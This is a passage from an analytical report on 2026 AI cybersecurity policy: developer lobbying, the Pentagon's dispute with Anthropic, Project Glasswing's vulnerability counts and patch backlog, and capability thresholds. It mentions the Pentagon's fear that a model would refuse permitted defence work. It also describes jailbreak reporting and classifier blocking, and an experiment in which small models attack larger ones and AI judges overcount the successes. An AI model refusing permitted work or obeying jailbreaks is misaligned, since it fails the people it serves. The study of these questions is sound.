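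Anthropic also turned some of its policy ideas into commitments when it negotiated the return of Fable 5. Some of these commitments, such as lending staff and computing power for government tests, would be expensive for a company with fewer engineers to copy. If officials came to expect the same commitments from every developer, the largest companies would have an advantage, whether or not Anthropic intended that.

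### Lobbying and election money

Federal lobbying reports show that Anthropic and OpenAI quickly increased their spending during 2026. Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and $1.97 million and $1.2 million in the second, according to Quartz (2026). In the third quarter they spent $2.11 million and $1.53 million, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, reported $2.15 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

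The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the three companies' third-quarter lobbying total at about $7.5 million, higher than the $5.79 million the companies declared. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods, since Nvidia uses a tax-law definition of lobbying while the other two use the definition in lobbying law. Comparisons between Nvidia and the two developers are therefore approximate.

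Older technology companies generally spend more on lobbying. Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress. Alphabet and Meta employed 174 of them.

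OpenAI's third-quarter filing has the clearest link to cybersecurity. The company contacted Congress, the White House and several departments about cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Without that protection, competitors that exchange details about attacks could be accused of collusion. Anthropic's topics included export controls, children's online safety and the cost of electricity for data centres.

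Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that these filings list spending and topics, but do not show whether a company changed a decision or which side it took. For example, OpenAI's published blueprint makes its position on model testing fairly clear, but its filing does not reveal that position.

Lobbying can also be a reaction to government action. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, lists rules on releasing new models among the main lobbying topics after the June shutdown of Fable. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, told the Financial Times that the industry was seeking government support as well as trying to deter regulation.

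Spending on elections appears to be much larger than spending on lobbying. The campaign group Tech Oversight (2026) claims that technology companies put more than $190 million into super PACs for the midterm elections. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give money directly to candidates. Anthropic and OpenAI together declared about $9.4 million in federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year. Tech Oversight's figure covers a wide group of companies, and it does not show how much of the money, if any, related to cybersecurity.

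### Putting staff and tools inside agencies

The Financial Times reported that the NSA uses Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers work inside the agency. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* notes that the newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the arrangement. The engineers adapt the model for the agency and support its use, which could include breaking into networks in China or Iran. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* reports that it is unclear whether the engineers take part in live operations.

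Such an arrangement gives the agency help from people who know the model well, while the company learns what the agency needs and becomes harder to replace. But the June order also made the NSA director responsible for deciding which commercial models count as covered frontier models. If the report is right, the agency judges Anthropic's and its competitors' models while relying on Anthropic's staff for some of its own work.

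There is no public evidence that these engineers took part in a review or affected a designation. The NSA could reduce the risk by keeping reviewers separate from the teams that use a supplier's products, and by disclosing that it does so. It may already keep them separate, but outsiders cannot check because the White House has not published the review framework.

OpenAI can also gain influence through the organisations that government wants to protect. OpenAI's *Daybreak* presents the programme as both a set of security products and a way to get access to models. Subsidised access may give water utilities and community banks protection they could not otherwise afford. Once they have built their security work around the product, they may also become paying customers and object to any rule that would take it away.

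### Helping to write the standards

Laws and orders often leave important terms undefined, and technical standards supply the definitions. If officials adopted the jailbreak severity scale that Anthropic and other companies are developing, a definition written largely by companies could influence whether a reported jailbreak leads to a minor fix or a recall. In June, Anthropic and the administration disagreed over which of those responses a reported jailbreak warranted.

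Companies can have an advantage in shaping the rules without acting improperly. PYMNTS observed in July that AI regulation was increasingly taking shape through committees, consultations and comment periods. Large developers can assign engineers and lawyers to all of these. A small utility with one IT employee probably won't comment on a draft standard, even if it later has to buy products that follow the standard.

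### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's access to officials did not protect it from the Defense Department. In February, after the company refused to drop its limits on military use, Trump and Hegseth accused it of endangering national security, and the department labelled it a supply chain risk.

The department had based the label on two separate rules, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. Over the summer, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other rule, and Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described the ruling as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

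The appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse national security work that the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by its contract. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that its motives did not matter. The Pentagon can continue to remove Claude from its systems and can stop contractors from using it on defence work. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. The company said it was considering seeking further review.

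The court's reasoning creates a problem for restricted access, which depends on the same power to decide what a model will refuse to do. Officials regard that control as a safeguard when Anthropic blocks a suspected criminal from writing an exploit, but the court accepted that it can be a security risk when the customer is the military. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so its reported use of Mythos also shows that the government treated Anthropic inconsistently.

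Like the Pentagon, the White House overruled Anthropic. In May, Kahn reported that it had blocked the company from giving more companies access to Mythos, on national security grounds. OpenAI did not face the same scrutiny when it expanded access to GPT-5.5, although tests showed that model was almost as capable. The block had ended by 2 June, when Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, but the export controls followed ten days later. Anthropic spent more on federal lobbying than OpenAI in each of the first three quarters of 2026, but had far more trouble with the administration.

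### Is this regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture means that rules come to serve the firms they govern more than the public. This can happen when companies persuade officials to weaken a rule that would have protected people, or when a leading company asks for a strict rule because its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow it.

Critics accused Anthropic of the second kind in November 2025, after the company reported a large cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight. Senator Chris Murphy had responded to the report by calling for tougher regulation. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to scare people into supporting rules that would shut out open-source competitors. LeCun worked for Meta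 at the time, though he was reportedly preparing to leave. Sacks had made a similar accusation.

Regulatory capture is hard to prove because a company can support a good rule for selfish reasons. A useful test is what officials would probably have done if the company had said nothing. Large lobbying budgets and frequent meetings show that a company is seeking influence, but not that it succeeded. Stronger evidence would include wording that officials copied from a company's draft, a sudden change after private contact without a convincing public reason, or a rule that burdens competitors while exempting the company that asked for it.

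The main requests compare with the results as follows:

| Who asked | Request | What the US government did | Did they stand to gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg | Do not sign the draft order | Delayed it for 12 days, then signed a version with a shorter review period | Yes for Musk and Zuckerberg, whose companies build advanced models |
| OpenAI | Give many trusted defenders better tools | Told CISA to help small operators and others obtain them | Yes, through more customers |
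| OpenAI | Lead a hub for sharing threats and urgent fixes | Created Gold Eagle, which deals with software flaws and not wider threat information | A little, through better information |
| OpenAI | Require CAISI tests, without power to block a release | Kept reviews voluntary and gave the NSA the power to designate models | Yes, through a predictable route to release |
| OpenAI | Replace state laws on frontier safety with one federal law | Had not done so by early November | Yes, through simpler rules |
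| Anthropic | Create a power to block unsafe models, based on outside assessments | Used existing export controls against Anthropic, without published criteria | Partly, since the power would bind Anthropic and its competitors |
| Anthropic | Accept limits on military surveillance and autonomous weapons | Labelled the company a supply chain risk | No, it lost military business |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others | Upgrade encryption | Had already called for the upgrade | A little, if customers buy new products |

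The result so far does not match LeCun's accusation. The government's framework reportedly covers only closed models, so its expectations apply to companies such as Anthropic and not to the open models that LeCun thought would be harmed. Anthropic may still have hoped for stricter rules on open models, but officials did not include them in the framework.

The cancelled signing is better evidence, and it points to the first kind of capture. A few people with private access to the president changed his plans at the last minute, and the final order was probably weaker. Their view was also unpopular among Republican voters. In a poll Kahn cites, 79% of them supported government testing before release, and 87% thought the government should be able to block models that threaten national security. The exact numbers should be treated with some caution because the poll's publisher, the Future of Life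 Institute, campaigns on the dangers of AI. More than 60 Trump supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had also signed a letter asking him for government testing and approval of powerful models.

Even so, this evidence does not prove that developers influenced the policy. Trump's public reason, that he feared losing the American lead over China, was consistent with his earlier opposition to regulation. The industry was also divided, since the two developers whose models had caused the alarm supported the draft. Two of OpenAI's April requests resemble parts of the June order, but officials could have concluded on their own that small operators needed help and that agencies and companies needed to coordinate.

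The strongest reply to concerns about regulatory capture is that governments cannot write sensible rules without the developers. Kahn notes that CAISI's experts may lack classified information about threats, or the advanced cybersecurity skills found elsewhere in government. If officials had refused to deal with companies for fear of capture, they would have learned about Mythos and the cryptographic weaknesses later and understood them less well.

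Officials' need for technical advice is a good reason to consult developers, but it doesn't explain why the consultation has to be secret. While the review framework is unpublished, outsiders can't compare it with what the companies requested. Officials could publish the framework together with the companies' comments without giving up any technical advice.

Governments can also build enough expertise to question what developers tell them. Britain did this when AISI designed its own Zero Energy test, although AISI still depended on OpenAI to provide the models.

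## Does restricted access give defenders a useful head start?

Restricted access has probably given large software companies a useful head start, because they can find a flaw in their own product, fix it and send customers an update. It has done much less for open-source projects. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 suspected flaws to their maintainers and knew of patches for 629.

A head start is the time defenders have to find and fix flaws before attackers obtain a comparable model. Its value depends on how long it lasts and how many serious flaws defenders fix in that time. A six-month head start is very useful to a company that can fix its software in three weeks, but of little use to one that needs eight months.

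### How long until attackers catch up?

OpenAI caught up with Anthropic in less than eight weeks. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and by the end of May AISI had found that GPT-5.5 was roughly as good as Mythos at attacking simulated networks. But OpenAI put safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5, so criminals couldn't use its full abilities unless they jailbroke it.

Open-weight models are a better guide to what attackers can get, because users can remove the safeguards and developers can't monitor what they do. AISI estimated in July that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that lag is counted from 7 April, attackers would have had a match for Mythos Preview between early August and early November.

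Anthropic expected a longer gap than AISI did. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027), and warned that they might release them without safeguards. The estimate from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was closer to AISI's. In *The Defender's Window*, written in the summer, he described open-weight models with cyber capabilities as "only a few months behind the frontier". Both companies sell security tools, which gives them a commercial reason to stress urgency that AISI does not have.

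On average, the open-weight model Kimi K3 got about as far through AISI's simulated attack as Claude Opus 4.6 had in April, but not as far as Mythos Preview. This suggests that open-weight models were still behind Mythos Preview. If the test conditions were similar, Kimi K3 was about as good as the model Anthropic had before Mythos.

So the head start on Mythos Preview lasted at least a few months, and it may be over by now. Developers have since built stronger models, and each one they restrict gives defenders a new head start. Defenders then have to search their software again, because the new model may find flaws that the old one missed. All these estimates assume that nobody steals a restricted model.

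### What the first users found

About a month after launching Project Glasswing, Anthropic announced that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

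Firefox is the best-documented success because Mozilla reported repairs as well as discoveries. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026), a paper on the economics of finding and fixing flaws. Mozilla connected the model to its existing system for testing code, removing duplicate reports and releasing patches.

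In October Anthropic gave a much larger total. CNA reported that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own search of open-source software had found 5,500 more by October. Over 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical. Anthropic had surveyed only a limited number of partners and thought the true impact was at least five times greater.

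These totals count the flaws that partners found but don't show how many they fixed. When Anthropic launched the project, it promised to report publicly within 90 days on the vulnerabilities fixed, as far as it could disclose them. Without knowing how many of the 129,000 flaws were fixed, outsiders cannot tell how much safer the partners' software became.

Still, large companies have been fixing more flaws. Anthropic said in its May update that the security company Palo Alto Networks had included over five times as many patches as usual in its latest release. Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, including nearly 1,100 that month, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). It averaged around 100 a month in 2025. Both companies were Glasswing launch partners, but Microsoft may have found many of these flaws with other tools, so the increase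 may not all be due to Mythos.

### Why VulnCheck's count is so much lower

In an analysis released on 9 November, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security data company VulnCheck, found that only 217 flaws had been marked as fixed after seven months of Glasswing (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). He called Glasswing's findings "underwhelming" and said they were overwhelming maintainers.

Garrity's figure of 217 and Anthropic's figure of 129,000 refer to different software. Garrity examined Anthropic's public records, which cover only the company's own search of open-source projects. Partners could search open-source code too, but many used the model on their own products. If a bank finds and fixes a flaw in its payment system, the repair doesn't appear in the public records.

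The records also count findings at different stages. Claude suggests a candidate, which may be wrong. An outside security firm may then try to reproduce the problem. Anthropic reports it privately to the maintainers, who decide whether to write a patch. Anthropic also keeps a public ledger, where each finding first appears as a coded fingerprint. When Anthropic later publishes the details, outsiders can use the fingerprint to check that the details haven't changed.

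| What is counted | Number | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| Partners' verified flaws, April to July | At least 129,000 | Reported by a limited number of partners |
| Candidates in open-source software | 37,966 | Everything Claude suggested, mostly unchecked |
| Findings in the ledger | 7,349 | 19.4% of the candidates |
| Findings left in the ledger after removing duplicates and withdrawals | 5,276 | Garrity's "validated" flaws |
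| Findings reported to maintainers | 5,087 | Some may be false alarms |
| Findings patched, according to Anthropic's dashboard | 629 | 12.4% of those reported |
| Findings marked fixed in the ledger | 217 | 4.1% of the 5,276 |

Every row except the first uses Anthropic's records of 2 November. The press report on Garrity's analysis gets two percentages wrong. It says that 4,866 of the 5,276 flaws, or "almost 13%", had been reported to maintainers and were awaiting a fix, but 4,866 is 92% of 5,276. The 13% seems to be their share of all 37,966 candidates. The report also puts the 217 fixes at less than 0.5% of the candidates, when they are 0.57%. That percentage isn't very informative anyway, because nobody can fix a candidate that isn't a real flaw or that no maintainer has heard about.

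"Validated" is also too strong a word for the 5,276, because outside firms had not checked 3,225 of the 5,087 findings reported to maintainers. Anthropic (2026) warns on its dashboard that these may contain false positives.

### How long would the backlog take to clear?

According to Garrity's figures, maintainers fixed 217 of 5,276 flaws in seven months. At that rate, they would need more than 13 years to fix the remaining 5,059, even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

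The calculation shows how far repairs lag behind reports, but it is a poor forecast because the ledger omits some repairs. Anthropic's dashboard lists almost three times as many, which means maintainers fixed about 90 flaws a month. At that rate, they would clear the remaining 4,458 reports in about four years. Even the higher count may be too low, since some maintainers fix flaws without publishing a notice.

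Slow record-keeping probably explains part of the gap. Garrity (2026) reports in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic had updated the ledger in occasional large batches and that its disclosure policy includes a 45-day wait after a patch. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) describes the same problem around the start of September, when the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger 202. By November, the dashboard figure had risen by 208 and the ledger figure by only 15. Anthropic has not explained the difference.

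The repair rate also roughly doubled between June, when the dashboard showed 97 patches for 1,596 reports (6%), and November. Some of the increase came from Anthropic removing many duplicate reports from its count, according to *About this dashboard* (2026). But the number of patches also rose more than sixfold.

A simple count also gives every flaw equal weight, however dangerous it is. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The flaw could have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that a customer could not tell from the real one. Repairing it may have prevented more harm than hundreds of minor fixes.

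Claude's severity ratings don't reliably separate serious flaws from minor ones. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If Claude overrates severity as much in findings that maintainers haven't rated, far fewer serious flaws are waiting for a patch than its ratings suggest.

Anthropic reports that outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but it counts a finding as confirmed even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. The figure therefore measures how often Claude's findings were real bugs, some of which may not be new or worth fixing.

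### The curl maintainers' experience

AI-generated security reports can burden the people who receive them. The curl project makes software that transfers data over the internet and is built into a huge number of other products. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended its paid reward scheme for security reports in January 2026 because it was receiving so many poor AI-generated ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

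According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities when it first examined curl. Stenberg's team spent several hours on them and confirmed one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug.

In late October curl joined OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that searches open-source projects for flaws. On 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one was backwards, since the suggested patch would have created the flaw that the report warned about.

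Stenberg still thought the reports were of high quality, because 41 of the 45 identified something to fix. He objected that they were "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Most described problems that no user had ever run into. The reports were also too long. A few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but the maintainers more often had to write the fix themselves. Eleven of the bugs were still pending when he wrote his account. He was considering whether curl should stay in the scheme if later findings were equally trivial.

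Curl may be an unusually hard target. Many researchers already search it with AI tools, and by November 2026, its maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. The project had also recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity flaw. Less closely examined software probably contains more serious flaws, but its maintainers may have less time to deal with them.

Other maintainers have been more positive. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people, and sometimes better. He explained that an engineer can check a report right away when it includes a working exploit.

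### Why repair is the bottleneck

Pesoli and his co-authors argue that AI has moved the main difficulty from finding flaws to repairing them. Pesoli and colleagues break the work into stages and calculate the cost of each accepted fix roughly as follows:

cost per fix = (finding + checking + preparing a patch + maintainer's review) ÷ (candidates × share that are real)

Suppose a model flags 1,000 possible flaws at $20 each, and half are real. An engineer takes two hours to check each one. For each real flaw, preparing a patch takes five hours, and a maintainer spends five more reviewing and releasing it. If all this work is paid at $100 an hour, the model costs $20,000 and the people cost $700,000. Each fix therefore costs $1,440, and would still cost $1,400 if the model were free.

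These numbers are invented, but they show why better or cheaper discovery has had a limited effect. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, so reports may wait because there is nobody to pay for the extra hours.

Early results from Anthropic's search fit this argument. Tuskira, which sells vulnerability management tools, studied about nine weeks of Anthropic's reports. It found that maintainers received reports of about 25 verified flaws a day and visibly fixed about 1.5 a day, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026). Maintainers weren't ignoring the reports, which they typically acknowledged within about five hours. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

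Anthropic agrees with much of this. It has said since the spring that people's capacity to check, report and patch flaws is the bottleneck, and many of its partners now use Mythos to write patches as well as to find flaws. The model can reduce the effort of writing a patch, but a maintainer must still decide whether the patch is safe to release to everyone who depends on the software.

*New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, from the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argues that efforts to secure open-source software only by finding and disclosing flaws will probably fail if they ignore whether projects are healthy enough to respond.

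#### From a patch to a protected computer

Businesses often test a patch before they install it, because it can break something else. Tuskira estimated that large organisations install a fix three to five months after someone privately reports the flaw to the maintainer. Tuskira sells a remedy for this delay, which gives it a reason to estimate high. Browsers that update themselves get fixes much sooner.

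The time it takes to get fixes installed uses up much of the head start. If open-weight models take seven months to catch up and getting a fix installed takes three, defenders can fix the flaws they report in the first four months before attackers catch up. If open-weight models take four months and a fix takes five, even a flaw reported on the first day will stay open for a month after attackers catch up. The wolfSSL flaw is a difficult case, because organisations take longer to test changes to encryption software and to software built into devices.

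Attackers also learn from patches. Anthropic's security team reported in June that Mythos Preview had turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. An attacker with a comparable model could use such exploits against any organisation that was slow to update.

Some patches only partly work. Oren Yomtov of Terra Security examined public vulnerability records and found that the share of open-source fixes later reported as broken rose about eightfold in 2026, from a low level. Help Net Security's *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* (2026) describes how the developers of Roundcube, an email program, needed three more rounds of fixes after their first patch missed several forms of the same attack. The increase may partly reflect closer inspection, since AI tools also make patches easier to examine. Still,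 some of the repairs counted above probably left the flaw partly open.

### Anthropic's concession and response

On 8 October Anthropic (2026) said that Glasswing partners had found many vulnerabilities, but acknowledged that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It launched the Anthropic Cyber Mission, a long-term effort to help defenders, with two initial programmes. One sends engineers, models and threat research to the people who protect the control systems of power grids, water systems and transport. The other is OSS Scanner, the service that curl joined.

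OSS Scanner sends Claude's findings straight to maintainers who sign up, without a person checking them first. This removes the backlog at Anthropic, which by then had found more than 29,000 candidates but manually reviewed only about 6,000. However, the maintainers now have to check the findings themselves, a criticism Garrity also makes.

The scanner did well in an early test. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that penetration testers assessed 97 findings from 48 projects. Anthropic reported that 85 met its standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was wrong. This doesn't contradict curl's experience, because the testers assessed only findings rated high or critical, and the scanner had rated 44 of curl's 45 findings as low.

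Anthropic has tried to limit the burden on maintainers. They can tell the scanner what to test and how to rate severity, and they can pause the reports. Unchecked findings carry no 90-day deadline for publication. The company also recommends the service only to teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. That is sensible, but the scanner therefore does little for the projects with the longest backlogs.

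Money for repairs might help those projects more. In August Anthropic put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security. TNW (2026) reports that the fund will support patching, automation, and designs that rule out whole classes of attack. If the credits cover only the use of Anthropic's models, they will not pay maintainers to work more hours.

### How much did the restriction itself help?

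A fair test would compare Glasswing with a general release of Mythos Preview in April. More defenders and attackers could have used the model under a general release. Nobody can directly observe what would have happened, and the available evidence is mixed.

Some evidence suggests that defenders didn't need the restricted model. In May Anthropic reported that customers had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Security, which used the less capable Claude Opus 4.7. By then open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws Anthropic had disclosed to them. Companies fixing their own code with a weaker model made faster progress than volunteers receiving reports from a stronger one, though the two groups of flaws may differ in severity.

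Security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, rejected the common belief that Mythos, the restricted model, was better than other models at finding flaws, and criticised Anthropic for not releasing enough data to check its claims. The developers of OpenSSH, software for logging in to computers remotely, have seen several cases where AI tools identified a flaw and a different researcher later found it independently. If researchers keep finding the same flaws, attackers may find them too, with or without Mythos. That makes each repair more valuable, but restricting one model doesn't keep the flaws hidden.

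Attackers had exploited few of these flaws by the summer. VulnCheck confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI help in the first half of 2026, about the same rate as for other flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). Those 14 included only one of the 126 published flaws from Glasswing. Garrity, although critical of Anthropic's figures, concluded that frontier models had so far been more likely to help defenders. The result is consistent with a useful head start, but attackers ignore most flaws in any year, and open-weight models had probably not caught up by the end of this period.

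Mythos Preview stood out more clearly in AISI's tests of whole attacks, which Claude Opus 4.6 could not complete. Restricting it may therefore have done more to slow attackers' use of flaws than to keep them from finding flaws. If so, defenders should spend much of the head start installing patches. The small water utility in the earlier example would then gain more from help installing updates than from a better way to find flaws.

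## Can anyone measure which models should be restricted?

Testers can measure what a model does in a particular test, but nobody has agreed on which results justify restricting it. OpenAI and Anthropic each apply their own criteria, and the US government uses a classified test. The June dispute over Fable 5 was hard to settle partly because the two sides had no common way to judge how serious a jailbreak was.

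### How developers set their thresholds

Many large developers have a written policy on dangerous capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, sets out the usual steps in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A company names the risks that concern it, sets a capability threshold for stronger safeguards, tests each model against that threshold, and adds the safeguards if the model reaches it. All the Forum's members list advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but the Forum concedes that setting and testing thresholds for them is hard.

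OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes two levels of cyber capability, "High" and, above it, "Critical". *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) defines a High model as one that can develop working zero-day exploits that break into well-defended systems remotely, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. The 2025 version of the framework reserves Critical for models that need far less human help. Such a model could find and exploit zero-days in many hardened real-world systems by itself, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

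OpenAI first treated a model as High on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It did so as a precaution, having said in December that it would plan as though each new model could reach that level. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, and on 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model. OpenAI went from High to Critical in about seven months, and both times it started treating a model as more dangerous before it was sure.

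Outsiders can read OpenAI's definitions and any scores it publishes, but the definitions contain no numbers. So two people could agree on Irregular's test results for Astra and still disagree about whether Astra is a Critical model.

Anthropic has described its threshold in more general terms. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos-class models had "reached a threshold where they present significant risks". Its more detailed criteria apply to requests, because Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. In July Anthropic published the four categories that Fable 5's classifiers use:

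- **Prohibited use**, such as ransomware or sabotaging a power plant, helps attackers much more than defenders. Anthropic means to block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use** includes penetration testing and writing exploits. Anthropic blocks it on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.
- **Low-risk dual use** includes scanning systems that are open to the public. Anthropic allows many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction to be safe.
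- **Benign use** includes debugging and installing patches. Anthropic regards any blocks here as probable mistakes.

Searching for vulnerabilities can fall into either dual-use category, depending on what other models can do. Anthropic considers it useful for Fable to find and fix flaws that widely available models can also find, but wants the classifiers to block requests to find flaws those models can't. Anyone with an account can see which requests Fable blocks, and researchers can report jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security problems to companies. But when Fable blocks a request, outsiders don't see what it would have found, so they can't easily check whether other models could have found the same flaw.

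The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that company frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. Without a numerical threshold, outsiders also have difficulty noticing if a company becomes more lenient.

### What the government's test lets outsiders check

The NSA's benchmark, which the June order created, is more secret than either company's criteria. The unpublished framework around it reportedly covers only closed, "state-of-the-art" models. People briefed on the framework told Axios that it would probably exclude many companies with less advanced systems.

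"State-of-the-art" is an odd condition for a safety threshold, because it compares a model with its competitors. A model as capable as Mythos Preview was among the best in April 2026. Once several better models exist, it may no longer meet the condition, although an attacker could do as much damage with it as before.

| Threshold | What it depends on | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High and Critical | What the model can do against well-defended systems, and with how much human help | The definitions and the scores OpenAI publishes, but not which scores are enough |
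| Anthropic's criteria for Fable 5 | Whether a request helps attackers more than defenders, and what other models can already do | Which requests the public model blocks, but not what it would have answered |
| The NSA's benchmark | Results on a classified test of cyber capability | Nothing about the test, and whether a review took place only if someone discloses it |

### Building a better test

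Published tests can also stop being useful. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. Once models solve nearly every challenge, the test can no longer show which is stronger. Many tests also use flaws already explained online, so a model may partly be reproducing its training data.

Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) describes how Irregular tried to solve both problems. Its benchmark, FrontierCyber, uses real phones, databases, online services and networks with their normal defences. Irregular plants no flaws and gives no hints, but it does leave tripwires that show when a model has got partway. For instance, a web browser shouldn't be able to detect which other apps are on a phone, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name turns up in the model's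 reasoning, the model has very likely got past the browser's limits.

This is closer to the "well-defended systems" in OpenAI's definition, but nobody knows in advance whether a real phone has a usable flaw, whereas testers who plant a flaw know roughly how hard it is to find. Irregular estimates the difficulty from factors such as the strength of the defences and how many people have already searched the system, then compares its estimate with what models achieve. Any single estimate can be wrong, so the company draws conclusions only from the whole set of challenges.

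Even with a better test, evaluators must choose what to compare the model with. Suppose an expert using a new model can write an exploit in half the time it would take with only a search engine. The gain may be small compared with an expert using last year's AI models. Restricting the model might be justified under the first comparison but not the second. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question.

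### Two experiments on misleading scores

In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) studied what can go wrong between running a test and arriving at a score. In their first experiment, five copies of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on consumer hardware, tried to get harmful answers from two much larger models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each copy attempted three harmful tasks in each of 15 rounds, for a total of 225 attacks on each target. The tasks concerned phishing, computer intrusion and explosives.

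An AI judge counted 40% of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful. One of the researchers then read every answer the judge had counted and found no specific instructions that someone could act on. The judge had often counted a neatly structured refusal as a successful attack. For GPT-4o, a different AI judge counted 60.9% of attacks as successful, and the manual review found usable harmful content in 45.8%.

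A government office that refused to buy any model with a jailbreak rate above 30% would have rejected both models on the judges' figures, without learning that only one had given usable instructions in the manual review.

The manual figures come from one person who read each answer once and kept no record of the individual decisions, so nobody can tell how often a second reader would have agreed. To check the result, the researchers had three AI graders apply a published scoring guide. The two that scored every answer rated 42.7% and 44.0% of GPT-4o's answers as harmful, against 11.6% and 4.9% of Claude's, so the gap between the two models looks reliable. But the guide gives some credit for partial help, which the human reader did not, so the manual figure of zero for Claude depends on how strictly that reader defined harm.

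The score also depended on how long the attackers kept trying. Against GPT-4o, the judged success rate averaged 33.3% in the first two rounds and 65.8% in the last eight, so a tester who stopped after two rounds would have reported about half the later rate. Developers had replaced both target models by mid-2026, and the researchers did not repeat the experiment on newer ones. Their results are evidence about scoring methods, but they provide little evidence of how well Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks.

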